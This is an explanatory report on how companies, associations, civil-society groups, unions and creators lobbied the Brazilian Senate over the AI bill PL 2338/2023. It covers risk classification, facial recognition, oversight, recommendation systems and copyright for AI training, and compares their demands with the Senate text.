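# Lobbying and stakeholder positions on Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) in the Senate

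## The bill, the Senate committee and how outside groups reached it

PL 2338/2023 would set general rules for artificial intelligence in Brazil. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced the bill in 2023. A temporary Senate committee, known by its Portuguese initials as the CTIA, worked on it for sixteen months and wrote a full replacement text. The Senate passed that text on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where it was still awaiting a vote in late November 2026. While the Senate had the bill, technology companies, business associations, digital-rights groups, musicians, trade unionists and ministries put their case to the senators handling it.

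### Origin and outline

The Chamber had first passed PL 21/2020, an AI bill by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck. The Senate, as the revising house, set up a commission of jurists in 2022 to draft a replacement. The judge Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva chaired the commission, and the law professor Laura Schertel Mendes was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the proposed text. Pacheco then filed the jurists' draft as PL 2338/2023. Civil-society groups had objected that the commission had no Black or Indigenous jurists and took no account of regional balance, according to Ação Educativa's *A importância da Participação Social na Regulação da Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). The commission partly met this complaint by inviting a wider range of people to its public hearings.

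Mendes explained the bill's design to senators on 17 October 2023, in a hearing transcribed in Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). The first part gives people affected by AI systems the right to know that they are dealing with a machine, to receive an explanation of a decision, to contest it and to have a human involved. The second part sorts systems by risk. It places few duties on a spam filter but many, such as documentation and accuracy checks, on facial recognition that can put someone in prison. The bill prohibits uses it classes as excessive-risk. The third part divides oversight between one coordinating authority and existing sector regulators. The Senate later gave the coordinating role to the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority.

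### The committee

The Senate created the CTIA on 15 August 2023 with thirteen full members, who elected Carlos Viana chair and Marcos Pontes, a former science minister, vice-chair. Eduardo Gomes became rapporteur, so changes to the bill's wording went through his office. The committee had 120 days to finish, but the Senate extended the deadline five times, according to Senado Federal's *Requerimento n° 722, de 2023* (2023), the committee's official history. It closed on 17 December 2024.

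*Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), the official history of the bill, lists the replacement text as "Emenda nº 199-CCT". This label causes confusion because CCT is the abbreviation of the Senate's standing Science and Technology Committee, a different body from the CTIA. The label looks like a filing quirk, since the bill went from the CTIA straight to the full Senate, with Gomes as rapporteur at both stages. The CCT did review Brazil's public policies on AI in 2025, at Pontes's request (transcript, Senado Federal, 2025), but that work was separate from the bill.

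### Public hearings

Hearings were the most visible way for outside groups to reach the committee, and the hardest to join without an invitation. A senator had to request each hearing and the committee had to approve it. Pontes and Gomes each requested seven of the fourteen, and Pontes requested all four in 2024. Each speaker had ten minutes.

| Date | Subject | Organisations heard |
|---|---|---|
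| 17 Oct 2023 | The jurists' report | University of Brasília (2 seats), University of São Paulo (USP), National Data Protection Council, Data Privacy Brasil |
| 18 Oct 2023 | Universities and research | National Laboratory for Scientific Computing, USP, UFF, UFRGS |
| 19 Oct 2023 | General legal and technical questions | ANPD, PUC-SP, USP (2), Brazilian Diabetes Society, GovDADOS, Instituto da Hora, IP.Rec |
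| 19 Oct 2023 | Health | USP (2), UFPE, Unicamp, UFMG, Inovia |
| 24 Oct 2023 | Models of regulation | Anatel (telecoms regulator), ANPD, the national mint, Brazil-Canada Chamber of Commerce, ABES (software), University of Coimbra |
| 25 Oct 2023 | Jobs, risks and competitiveness | A federal court, Institute of Brazilian Lawyers, USP, services-sector parliamentary front, Brasscom (IT and digital firms), Instituto Janeraka, NIC.br, Senno |
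| 26 Oct 2023 | Rights, liability and governance | National prosecutors' council, USP, UFMG, Abranet (internet firms), Ibrac, A2IA, Lapin, Iris, Instituto Istart, Ministry of Justice |
| 31 Oct 2023 | Elections and information | CGI.br, USP, IDP, PUC-SP, ITS Rio, Palavra Aberta, ANJ (newspapers), Instituto Liberdade Digital, presidential communications office (Secom) |
| 31 Oct 2023 | Cybercrime | Military prosecutors, European Commission, Fiesp (São Paulo industry), Mozilla Foundation, Ministry of Justice |
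| 1 Nov 2023 | Industry, farming, finance and courts | Hospital das Clínicas, Zetta (fintechs), A2IA, Ibmec, Assespro-RJ (IT firms), ABDI, Rede Governança Brasil, National Council of Justice |
| 1 Jul 2024 | Risk categories | ABES, Movimento Brasil Competitivo, Talisman IA, Conselho Digital, National Cybersecurity Committee, CNI (industry), Abria (AI association) |
| 2 Jul 2024 | The bill as a whole | Bar association, UFMG, Reporters Without Borders, Transparência Brasil, CDR (digital rights), Assespro, USP, CUT (unions), Conexis (telecoms) |
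| 3 Jul 2024 | Governance of AI systems | Secom, Febraban (banks), Google, AEILIJ (children's authors), Munai, câmara-e.net (digital economy), USP, the musicians Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, Dublar (dubbing), Ubots |
| 4 Sep 2024 | Self-regulation | ITI (US technology industry), a lawyer, Centre for Information Policy Leadership, ITS Rio, CNI |

The committee's history lists 101 speaking seats, counting each speaker once per hearing, so someone listed at three hearings counts three times. The totals below group the seats by the organisation listed beside each speaker's name. Companies and business associations count as industry. NGOs and policy institutes count as civil society, whatever their funding. Ministries, regulators, courts, prosecutors and official councils count as government. One speaker was listed with both an official post and a business group, and her seat counts as industry.

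| Group | Oct–Nov 2023 | Jul–Sep 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Civil society | 11 | 5 | 16 |
| Creators | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Unions | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Government | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| Universities, professional bodies and others | 34 | 5 | 39 |
| **All seats** | **69** | **32** | **101** |

Industry held a quarter of the seats over the whole period, but its share rose sharply between the two rounds. In 2023 university academics held about a third of the seats, more than industry or government, and most hearings covered a broad theme such as health or elections. By July 2024, when Gomes had presented a draft, industry's share had risen from 14% to 47%, while civil society's stayed at 16%. Some of the classifications are debatable, and counting A2IA, the parliamentary front and the Centre for Information Policy Leadership as industry would raise its total to 29. In Senado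 Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Pontes also mentions a press report that some speakers' affiliations were wrong.

For comparison, *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) puts the private sector at 33.1% and civil society at 21.6% in the Chamber's 2025 hearings on the same bill. Its categories differ somewhat, so only the rough proportions are comparable.

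Groups also had to lobby for seats at the hearings. Pontes wanted five hearings in mid-2024 and agreed to three after Viana asked for a faster pace. Six of the seven seats on 1 July went to industry. Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) records that the next day Paula Guedes, speaking for the digital-rights coalition CDR, thanked Senator Alessandro Vieira for formally requesting extra names. Viana answered complaints about access by saying that the committee had turned no invitee away and had accepted every later suggestion (Senado Federal, *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2024). That may well be true, but it does not explain who was on the original list or why.

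Anyone could send a question through the Senate's e-Cidadania website, and Gomes read out thirteen questions and comments on the morning of 19 October 2023. Hearings are the most fully documented channel, with the speakers' names and complete transcripts.

### Written contributions and the 2024 consultation

Anyone could make a written submission. On 24 April 2024 Gomes presented a preliminary text and invited comments until 8 or 9 May. He called it a provisional view, released early for transparency.

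By 17 May the Senate had reported more than 2,000 pages of contributions to its public consultation, according to *Call for Transparency in the Public Consultation of Bill 2.338/2023* (2024), from the Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS). ITS complained that two weeks was short and that the Senate had published none of the submissions, and it asked for their immediate release. The jurists' commission had published all 102 contributions it received, and organisers of the consultations on Brazil's internet and data protection laws had also published all of theirs. ITS argued that without publication, nobody outside could compare the proposals while the debate was still going on.

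The committee extended the deadline to 22 May, and Gomes read his next report on 18 June. It is unclear whether the Senate ever released the full set.

Some groups published their own submissions. Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024) is a joint contribution from 24 business associations, addressed to Viana, Pontes and Gomes. Rony Vainzof, who had spoken for the São Paulo industry federation at the cybercrime hearing six months earlier, signed it. The consumer institute Idec (2024) sent line edits to the draft, with deletions and additions marked. A rapporteur's staff can paste such edits straight into a bill. Readers can also compare them with the final text, which outsiders cannot do for submissions that stayed in the Senate's files.

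Groups can also send open letters, such as ITS's request for transparency, without an invitation or a deadline. The sender publishes the letter from the start, so its text, date and signatories remain available, but there is usually no record of how senators received it.

### Amendments

Only a senator can file an amendment, so an outside group needs one willing to file its wording. Senators filed 198 amendments before the committee voted on 5 December 2024, including 47 on 2 December, the day before the vote was originally due. The committee accepted 27 in full and 58 in part (one, number 183, is on both lists). Senators filed another 45 for the plenary vote, but they withdrew 14 and Gomes recommended rejecting the rest, so anyone who wanted a change had to get it into the committee's text.

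The Senado Federal's history of the bill lists each amendment's number, date and senator, but not who drafted it. Pontes said that many people had written his Amendment 1, a complete alternative bill that he based on the 2023 hearings. In *How Big Tech Avoided Regulation in Brazil* (2025), by Spagnuolo, Dal Piva and colleagues, Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, describes lobbyists drafting texts for a parliamentary aide to present, though he was talking about Brazilian practice in general. Comparing a group's published proposal with an amendment's wording can show a shared source, but outsiders don't know whether most of the 198 amendments had one.

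### Private meetings and the missing lobbying law

Private access is the least documented channel, and most of what is public about it comes from the senators' own remarks. In Senado Federal's *15ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Gomes said that the April draft drew on the hearings, on technical notes and letters to his office, and on "countless" events he was invited to. While explaining why he would rely on existing regulators, he thanked associations from health, insurance, banking, fintech, retail and software. He credited CNI (the national industry confederation) and CDR with persuading him on a new chapter about promoting innovation. His thanks show that these groups had reached him before the consultation opened, but they are weak evidence of influence.

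Ministries had more direct access to Gomes, the rapporteur. At the same meeting Alexandre Padilha, the minister who handled relations with Congress, promised a single government contribution, and Gomes acknowledged earlier talks with several ministries. Pontes seemed uneasy about how much reached Gomes privately. Opening the 1 July hearing, he said he hoped the speakers' proposals would reach Gomes publicly, and added that Gomes had obviously been receiving many other "inputs". Two days later Gomes replied to critics that his office was open to anyone who wanted to contribute.

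Brazil had no law regulating lobbying when the Senate handled the bill and, according to Zanatta, still had none in September 2025. It is unconfirmed whether Congress had passed one by late 2026. SOMO's *Brazil* cites a journalists' count of 1,850 lobbying meetings by large technology companies between 2019 and 2025. The count includes meetings on every subject, so it indicates the companies' general access but is weak evidence of lobbying on this bill.

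### Why companies spoke through associations

Associations held 19 of industry's 25 seats at the hearings. Google was the only large technology company to speak in its own name, through a government-relations manager on 3 July 2024. The other five company seats went to smaller firms, including the startups Talisman IA and Munai.

The associations overlap. CNI represents Brazilian industry as a whole. Brasscom covers IT and digital companies, including multinationals such as IBM and Microsoft, and ABES covers software. Assespro is a federation of Brazilian IT business associations. The major technology companies fund Conselho Digital, and ITI, based in Washington, represents the industry in the United States. A company that belongs to several of these associations can have its view presented several times in one week without being listed as a speaker.

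Lobbying through an association also lets companies keep their own names out of a campaign. Google and Meta had campaigned openly against an earlier bill on online platforms, the so-called Fake News Bill, and Brazilian authorities investigated Google for using its homepage to do so. People involved in those negotiations told Spagnuolo and colleagues that technology lobbyists had also pressed national business confederations with little connection to the sector to oppose that bill. A demand from such a confederation appears to represent Brazilian employers generally. The same reasoning probably applied to the AI bill, though this is an inference from the earlier fight.

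Núcleo, a Brazilian news outlet, identified 75 government-relations professionals working directly for 15 technology companies in 2025. Meta had at least 19, Google (including YouTube) 13, and TikTok and Uber seven each. Two in three of the 75 had previously worked in government bodies. The reporters used snowball sampling on LinkedIn, starting from known profiles and following the site's recommendations to similar ones, and kept only people who described their own work as public policy or government relations. The true number is probably higher, because this method would miss staff without a profile or with a vague job title, and the reporters left out everyone employed by associations. But these teams work on everything their companies want from government, so the count doesn't show how many people worked on the AI bill in 2024.

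## What each side wanted on risk rules, platforms and oversight

By mid-2024, few of the groups heard by the senators opposed an AI law outright. They disagreed about how much the law itself should settle. Most business associations wanted general principles, with the details left to sector regulators. CDR and the unions wanted specific duties and rights written into the law. CDR supported the text that Gomes presented on 18 June 2024 but thought parts of it were too weak. Article numbers below refer to the mid-2024 drafts.

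### Which systems the law should cover

Brasscom made the broadest objection in October 2023. Its president, Affonso Parga Nina, told the committee that the proposal overstated the risks of AI and could act as a "handbrake" on the country, according to Senado Federal's *10ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). He wanted to regulate particular uses of AI, which existing agencies often cover. He argued, for example, that the health regulator Anvisa is there to regulate a medicine developed with AI.

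CNI's request was narrower. In Senado Federal's *22ª reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), CNI lawyer Christina Aires says that factories already run AI systems in which machines interact only with other machines and handle no personal data. She wanted the law to cover only high-risk systems, and only once they reached the market. Otherwise, she warned, developers would be programming with a regulator at their side. ABES also wanted a limited law, covering high-risk, excessive-risk and general-purpose systems (those that can serve many tasks).

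Much of the argument was about Article 12, which required a preliminary assessment of every system's risk level. Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of Talisman IA, objected that even a program for telling cats from dogs would need one. Marcelo Almeida of ABES called the assessment censorship. Paula Guedes of CDR replied the next day that it only determined which duties applied and did not stop anyone from developing or using a system (the exchange is in the Senado Federal transcript of 2 July). Guedes was right that this was not censorship, since developers and users would carry out the assessment themselves.

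The paperwork was a better reason to object. Luis Fernando Prado, a lawyer who spoke in September, pointed out that a system's developer and the organisation using it would both have to document an assessment and keep it for five years. As AI becomes part of ordinary software, a company could have to do this for almost every program it uses.

But a law limited to high-risk systems would also have excluded some that civil-society groups wanted covered. In 2020 the NGO Transparência Brasil surveyed AI tools used by public bodies, mostly federal ones. Its analyst Bianca Berti told senators that nobody had considered possible bias in 56% of the tools, and that 47% had no measure of whether they worked. She wanted a public register of all government systems, whatever their risk, and of at least the high-risk private ones. Low-risk government tools can still waste public money, and CNI's proposal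 would not have required anyone to disclose them.

The Senate text partly accommodates industry's position. It exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, and makes the preliminary assessment optional for most systems, but it still covers systems that are not high-risk.

### Whether regulators could extend the high-risk list

Article 14 listed high-risk uses, including critical infrastructure, education and the administration of justice. Article 15 let the oversight bodies add others, using criteria such as the number of people affected. Costa-Ribeiro feared that any popular product could qualify as high-risk. Patricia Peck, a technology lawyer, worried that a regulator could raise an AI system's risk level after companies had spent several years investing in it.

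CNI therefore asked for exhaustive lists. ABES opposed classifying risks in advance in the law and preferred to leave this to later decrees. It suggested building a new text from PL 21/2020 and Pontes's Amendment 1. Under that amendment, a committee of regulators, companies, academics and civil society would periodically revise a table scoring risks from 1 to 5 for probability and impact.

CNI and ABES both presented their requests as a remedy for uncertainty, but the requests were quite different. With a closed list, companies would know their duties, but Congress would have to change the law whenever a new danger appeared. Pontes's table would be easier to update, so companies would be less certain about their future duties. The table might even change more often than the list they had criticized.

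CDR supported an open list. Guedes argued that the power to update the list answered the common objection that a detailed law would soon be obsolete. The government was divided. It officially favoured an open list, but the industry ministry (MDIC) stressed legal certainty.

Ana Bialer, speaking for the business group Movimento Brasil Competitivo, accepted the basic structure but asked for clearer exceptions. She pointed out in July that the EU AI Act exempts some systems in its high-risk categories. They include systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, improve work a person has already done, detect patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or do preparatory work. This matters for Brazil's overloaded courts, where summarising a case file is very different from deciding the case.

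By September the draft exempted uses that do not determine a decision. Courtney Lang of ITI welcomed the exemption but, according to the Senado Federal's transcript, asked for exceptions closer to the European ones and suggested a six-month consultation on the criteria for adding new uses.

CDR wanted a longer list. Gomes had removed credit scoring, and Guedes asked him to restore it because access to credit affects many other rights and research had shown that automated scoring can discriminate. The Senate text leaves credit scoring off the list. It keeps the regulators' power to add uses and the exemptions for systems that play only a minor part in a decision.

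### Was the draft stricter than the EU AI Act?

Industry speakers often said that Brazil was copying the world's strictest AI law and then adding to it. Rodrigo Scotti of the AI association Abria cited an ITS count of 69 obligations in the Brazilian draft against 39 in the European act. According to the Senado Federal's transcript of 1 July, CNI showed a map of 37 countries on which Brazil was supposedly by far the most restrictive. A count of obligations doesn't measure how heavy each one is, so it is better to compare particular provisions.

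Industry was right about testing. Prado noted that the Brazilian draft applied even during a system's test phase, when developers expect to find faults. Article 2(8) of the EU act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Prado was also largely right about preliminary assessments, which the EU act requires a company to document only if the company claims that a system in a listed high-risk category is not high-risk.

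The comparison of the high-risk lists was less convincing. Bialer described the European list as exhaustive, but Article 7 of the act lets the European Commission add uses within the areas the list already covers. Brazil's regulators could also have changed their list, and would have had wider discretion to do so.

In other respects the Brazilian draft was more lenient. The EU act treats credit scoring as high-risk, with an exception for fraud detection. Costa-Ribeiro complained about fines of R$50 million or 2% of turnover, but the European maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. Industry had found several provisions stricter than the European ones. That is a good reason to amend those provisions, but it doesn't make the whole draft stricter.

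### Facial recognition and other prohibited uses

Article 13 prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, such as a camera network that compares the faces of passers-by with a police database. But it made exceptions for public security and criminal justice, where much of the controversy lies.

CDR wanted those exceptions removed. It considered them one of the two most urgent faults in the June text, along with the missing rule on credit scoring. It supports Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("take my face out of your sights"), a campaign for a complete ban on these uses. Guedes told senators that the technology reinforced discrimination against Black people and residents of poor urban areas, and wasted public money because it worked badly. Transparência Brasil also asked for a ban on facial recognition in public security.

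Peck criticised the same article for the opposite reason, saying that its exceptions were written for the police and left the rules for private security unclear. Shopping centres, banks, schools and sports stadiums already used such systems, and farms used drones to watch their boundaries. She wanted either a less detailed law or more exceptions.

Bialer was also concerned about the wording of the whole article. She said it was reasonable to ban a system built to spread sexual images of children, but the draft could also ban any system that somebody might misuse for that purpose. She compared this to banning knives because someone might kill with one.

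CDR welcomed the draft's complete ban on autonomous weapons but lost on facial recognition. The Senate text keeps the general prohibition and the exceptions for criminal investigations, missing people and the capture of fugitives, among other cases. This compromise is not unusual, since the EU act also bans live facial recognition by police in public places with exceptions.

### Individual rights and liability

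Articles 5 and 6 gave people affected by AI systems rights that they could invoke themselves. ITI asked the committee to delete both articles and rely on the duties that Article 18 placed on developers of high-risk systems. Lang argued that harm usually arises when somebody puts a system to use, and that companies might have to collect more personal data to honour some of the rights.

The right to an explanation was especially contentious. Felipe França, director of Conselho Digital, said more accurate systems are often harder to explain, and gave the example of a flood warning that combines several complex models. Prado complained that the draft used "explainability" three times without defining it.

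Some people outside industry also doubted that AI systems could be fully explained. Demi Getschko, head of NIC.br, the body that runs Brazil's internet domain registry, told senators in 2023 that nobody can fully explain why a self-taught chess program beats a grandmaster. He said a grandmaster who knew why could play the opposite move and stop it.

Berti wanted a more modest kind of explanation, in which organisations disclose a system's purpose, model type, input data, outputs, accuracy and influence on the decision. A company could provide all of this without tracing every calculation inside the model. But a person refused a service might still not learn why they in particular were refused, and França's objection is hardest to answer on this point.

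The jurists' original draft held suppliers and operators of high-risk systems liable for damage even without proof of fault. In October 2023, Luciano Vieira de Araújo, a University of São Paulo professor, said his team planned to use AI in a free online course on public procurement, which had more than 25,000 people enrolled, to adapt the teaching to each student's level. Because the bill classed education as high-risk, he expected the possible liability to deter the volunteer teachers.

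Costa-Ribeiro preferred to rely on existing law. He said the Civil Code already requires companies to repair damage they cause, and that in consumer cases the company may have to prove it was not responsible. The Senate text largely takes this approach, leaving consumer claims to the Consumer Defence Code and most others to the Civil Code.

### Protection for workers

The union confederation CUT wanted the committee to adopt all of Senator Fabiano Contarato's Amendment 53, which Gomes had accepted only in part. CUT's lawyer, Carlos Coninck Júnior, explained the differences, according to Senado Federal's transcript of 2 July. The full amendment would have made every body in the new oversight system responsible for rules protecting work, while Gomes's text gave that responsibility only to a council of regulators. The amendment also called for training to keep existing staff in work and for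 active union participation, whereas Gomes's text merely "valued" collective agreements.

Coninck still described the draft as good and ready for a vote, but he criticized it for having too little detail on who would bargain for workers when an employer introduced AI.

For CNI, Aires said that professional education was the best protection against automation because it would let workers move to other jobs and use the new tools. CUT also wanted training, but training alone gives workers no say in whether or how an employer automates. The Senate text deals with work mainly through guidelines for public bodies, which is much less than CUT requested.

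### Who should supervise

Brasscom opposed a central AI agency. Nina said technology moves too fast for such an agency, and that Congress would soon be debating another one for quantum computing. Araújo warned of a "superagency" that would have to coordinate all the other regulators and hold a public hearing before each new rule.

CNI wanted the regulator with the most expertise in a sector to oversee that sector. It doubted that one authority could afford to supervise the whole economy, and feared that companies would face overlapping rules. The telecoms association Conexis also favoured sector regulators, but was concerned that telecoms companies would have a regulator from the first day while companies in unregulated sectors might have none. Conexis president Marcos Ferrari recommended more self-regulation, saying that his industry could write a code in about four months, whereas an agency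 rule might take over two years.

Rodrigo Badaró of the Brazilian Bar Association warned that without a national law, Brazil would end up with a confusing mix of requirements. Courts, prosecutors and government lawyers were already discussing their own AI rules, and he expected states and municipalities to follow.

CDR backed Gomes's division of oversight between the ANPD and the sector regulators. It particularly wanted the planned advisory council, with seats for civil society. Transparência Brasil asked for stronger representation of rights groups in the oversight system. The ANPD had argued in 2023 for the coordinating role, and even Pontes, who shared most of industry's objections to the bill, proposed giving it that role (Senado Federal's transcript of 1 July). By then the main question was how much power the ANPD would have over the other regulators. The Senate text keeps oversight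 shared between them.

### The recommendation-systems clause

Article 14, item XIII of the June draft classed the production, recommendation and distribution of content by internet services as high-risk if it was large-scale, mostly automated and aimed at maximising engagement and the time people spent on the services. This would have covered most social media feeds. Platforms would have had to carry out impact assessments and answer to the new oversight system for how their feeds worked.

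França read the clause aloud on 1 July and said he was unsure what risk Gomes had in mind. He said feeds had stopped being chronological long ago, so someone who likes football and travel sees posts about those and perhaps none about cooking. He suspected that the clause was really aimed at disinformation or hate speech, and warned of effects on freedom of expression. He thought this debate belonged with the Fake News Bill, PL 2630.

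Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders, the press-freedom organisation, defended the clause the following day. He said that search engines and social networks supply about two-thirds of the traffic to online news sites worldwide, and that their recommendation systems often favour advertising revenue and sensational material over quality. He praised the draft for making information integrity a founding principle and rejected the claim that the bill would restrict the circulation of information.

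The censorship objection was weak against the clause itself. High-risk status brought testing, documentation and oversight duties, and the clause did not require platforms to remove any posts. The objection had more force against a related provision, which let regulators extend the high-risk category to systems that threatened information integrity, the democratic process or political pluralism. To apply it, a public authority would have to judge which information was reliable, and a cautious platform might demote lawful posts.

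França's suggestion that senators leave the matter to another bill, PL 2630, had some precedent in the EU, which regulates platforms' recommendation systems mainly through its Digital Services Act. But PL 2630 had already stalled in the Chamber, so moving the subject there would in practice have left the platforms without new rules.

Gomes seemed uneasy with the subject even though his own text included it. Opening the 2 July hearing, he said AI regulation could not be mixed with elections or freedom of expression. The clause still stayed in the bill until December, when the committee removed it through an amendment by Senator Marcos Rogério. Information integrity remained in the bill, with a definition that also protects free expression.

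The Senate text deletes the clause and also leaves to separate legislation the rules on online content that could affect free expression, including rules on AI used for moderation and recommendation. This probably stops regulators from using their power over the high-risk list to restore the clause.

### Demands and results

| Demand | Proponent | Result in the Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only high-risk systems, or those plus excessive-risk and general-purpose ones | CNI, ABES | Rejected, but research and testing before market entry are exempt |
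| Loosen the preliminary assessment | Talisman IA, Prado | Mostly accepted: optional for most systems |
| Close the high-risk list | CNI | Rejected: regulators can add uses |
| Exempt uses with little influence on decisions | Movimento Brasil Competitivo, ITI | Accepted |
| Class credit scoring as high-risk | CDR | Rejected |
| Ban live facial recognition without policing exceptions | CDR | Rejected: exceptions remain |
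| Rely on existing liability law | Talisman IA | Largely accepted |
| Adopt Amendment 53 on work in full | CUT | Rejected: mainly guidelines |
| Have no central AI authority | Brasscom | Rejected: the ANPD coordinates sector regulators |
| Keep recommendation systems off the high-risk list | Conselho Digital | Accepted |
| Keep information integrity in the bill | Reporters Without Borders | Accepted, with protection for free expression |

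## The dispute over copyright and AI training

Musicians, publishers and other rights holders got more from the Senate than the unions or digital-rights groups did. Articles 62 to 66 of the December 2024 text require AI developers to pay for the protected works they use. Technology and farming associations asked senators to delete these provisions a week before the plenary vote, and the dispute has since moved to the Chamber of Deputies.

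### What the Senate text requires

*Indicação 76/2026* (Gandelman, 2026) reproduces the five articles, which cover copyright and the related rights of performers, record producers and broadcasters. They apply to every stage of development, from mining (automated analysis of large amounts of text or data) through training and testing to a system's application.

Under Article 62, a developer that uses protected content must publish a summary of it on an easily accessible website. The developer can still protect trade secrets, and later regulations would settle how detailed the summary has to be.

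Article 63 lets scientific, research and educational institutions, museums, public archives and libraries mine protected works for AI research and development if they have lawful access and a non-commercial purpose. They may use only as much as they need, without harming the rights holders' economic interests or competing with normal sales of the works. They must store copies securely and only for as long as necessary, and may not display or distribute them. An institution loses the exemption if it is linked to a for-profit company that supplies AI systems, so a developer can't route its training through a laboratory it controls. Public or private bodies may also mine data to combat copyright infringement.

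Earlier drafts exempted journalism too. Luca Schirru, a copyright specialist at the research institute Ibict, asked for that exemption to be restored when he spoke to Congress's advisory council on media in August 2026, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026). He gave the example of Aos Fatos, a fact-checking project that searches social networks for phrases associated with disinformation. Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais* still listed journalism as exempt on the day of the plenary vote, so either the exemption was removed very late or the outlet was describing an older draft.

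In all other cases, Article 64 lets a rights holder prohibit the use. If the refusal comes after training, the developer may still owe damages. The article doesn't require developers to offer any technical means of refusing. Senator Mecias de Jesus's Amendment 220 would have let rights holders refuse automatically and work by work, but the final text has no such clause.

Article 65 requires developers to pay rights holders for using their works in mining, training or development. Rights holders can negotiate directly or collectively, or let a developer use their works for free. The text sets no rate, but the payment must be reasonable and proportionate, taking into account the developer's size and how far the system's output competes with the original works. Only rights holders living in Brazil, or in a country that gives Brazilians equivalent protection, can claim payment. Article 66 requires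 AI systems that use a person's image or voice to respect the personality rights in the Civil Code.

The bill's copyright section does not require prior permission to use protected works, although Brazil's Copyright Law generally does. *Direitos de autor e direitos conexos no PL 2338/2023* (2025), a presentation by the culture ministry's copyright office, the Secretaria de Direitos Autorais e Intelectuais, includes a table matching authors' rights to articles of the bill, but the space beside prior authorisation is blank. The section doesn't explain whether the general rule would still apply to AI training, so the question could easily end up in court.

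### An example: training on a song catalogue

A São Paulo company that wanted to train a commercial music generator on 10,000 Brazilian songs could not use the Article 63 exemption, even if it bought every recording, because its purpose is commercial. It would have to publish a summary of the catalogue and respect any refusals. A song usually involves separate rights in the composition and the recording, so if the composer owns the composition and refuses, the developer would probably have to leave the song out, even if the record company agrees.

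The company then has to negotiate payment, perhaps with a collecting society for most songs and directly with one large record company. A startup could argue for a lower price than a multinational would pay. A company should pay more for a generator whose songs replace the originals on playlists than for a tool that identifies chords. The money goes to whoever owns the rights, so a composer who has sold them to a publisher may get nothing under the bill.

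If another composer refuses after the model is finished, the company may owe damages, but the section has no rule on whether it must also retrain the model. If the generator imitates a recognisable singer, the singer's personality rights are also relevant.

Developers might avoid most of this by training the model abroad. Sérgio Branco, a director of ITS, told the advisory council that under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, a Brazilian author has to contest foreign training in the country where it happens. If that country allows training without payment, Brazil could end up importing the finished model, with no payment to Brazilian authors and no AI industry of its own.

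### What creators asked for and what they got

Organisations from the music, audiovisual, publishing, drama and journalism sectors wrote to senators on 8 April 2024, sixteen days before Gomes presented his preliminary text. They argued that AI developers were already breaking the law by using protected works on a huge scale without permission (Pró-Música Brasil, 2024). The letter's two signatories were Paulo Rosa, president of the record producers' association Pró-Música Brasil, and Sydney Sanches, president of the Brazilian lawyers' institute (IAB).

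| Request in the April letter | Result in the Senate text |
|---|---|
| Prior authorisation for mining and AI development | Rejected: rights holders can only refuse |
| Payment | Accepted, with limits for rights holders abroad |
| Transparency and control over the use of works | Partly accepted: a published summary |
| Narrow exceptions, none for commercial training | Mostly accepted, but rights holders can't refuse exempt uses |
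| No intellectual property protection for AI output | Absent from the copyright section |
| Developers liable without proof of fault | Rejected: mostly existing liability law |
| Burden of proof always on developers | Absent from the copyright section |

The loss of prior authorisation matters most. When developers need permission, a rights holder can hold out for a better price, and developers can't use the work if the rights holder doesn't reply. Under Article 64, the rights holder has to act to stop the use, and may not know that a developer is using the work until the summary appears.

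The campaign combined artists' concerns with ordinary business lobbying. In Pró-Música Brasil's *Mercado fonográfico defende a criatividade humana* (2024), a sponsored newspaper article published in September, Rosa said that creators welcome AI that helps human artists but reject tools that replace them. Gomes had received the letter's proposals by the time the article appeared. Pró-Música Brasil belongs to IFPI, the international recording industry federation, and to the Human Artistry Campaign, an international movement for responsible AI.

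Well-known artists became more prominent as the votes approached. At the committee's meeting on 5 December, Senator Randolfe Rodrigues presented a letter signed by Caetano Veloso, Gilberto Gil, Chico Buarque, Fernanda Torres and many others that supported the copyright protections in Gomes's text, according to Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2024). Five days later, a group that included the singers Paula Fernandes and Marina Sena met Pacheco just before the plenary session. Paula Lavigne, president of the artists' association Procure Saber, was with them and told Congresso em Foco that the bill defended a broad right covering music, newspaper articles and even cake recipes.

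### The business associations' case

Twenty-two associations signed Brasscom's *Por regras equilibradas de direitos autorais e pela competitividade do Brasil* (2024), a note to the committee dated 3 December. They include ABES, Assespro, startup and data-centre associations and the American Chamber of Commerce for Brazil. Nine represent farming or its suppliers, including garlic growers and natural-rubber producers. CNI did not sign, and two days later Gomes named CNI among the organisations that broadly agreed with his text.

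The associations predicted that compulsory payment and disclosure would make training commercial AI in Brazil unviable. They argued that developers would train fewer models on Brazilian Portuguese and that everyone from farmers to people correcting an email would have worse tools. They also expected Brazil to lose technology jobs, as well as investment in data centres and in the renewable energy to run them.

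They asked senators to remove the copyright provisions and debate them separately. Failing that, they wanted the law to declare AI training lawful and let rights holders opt out.

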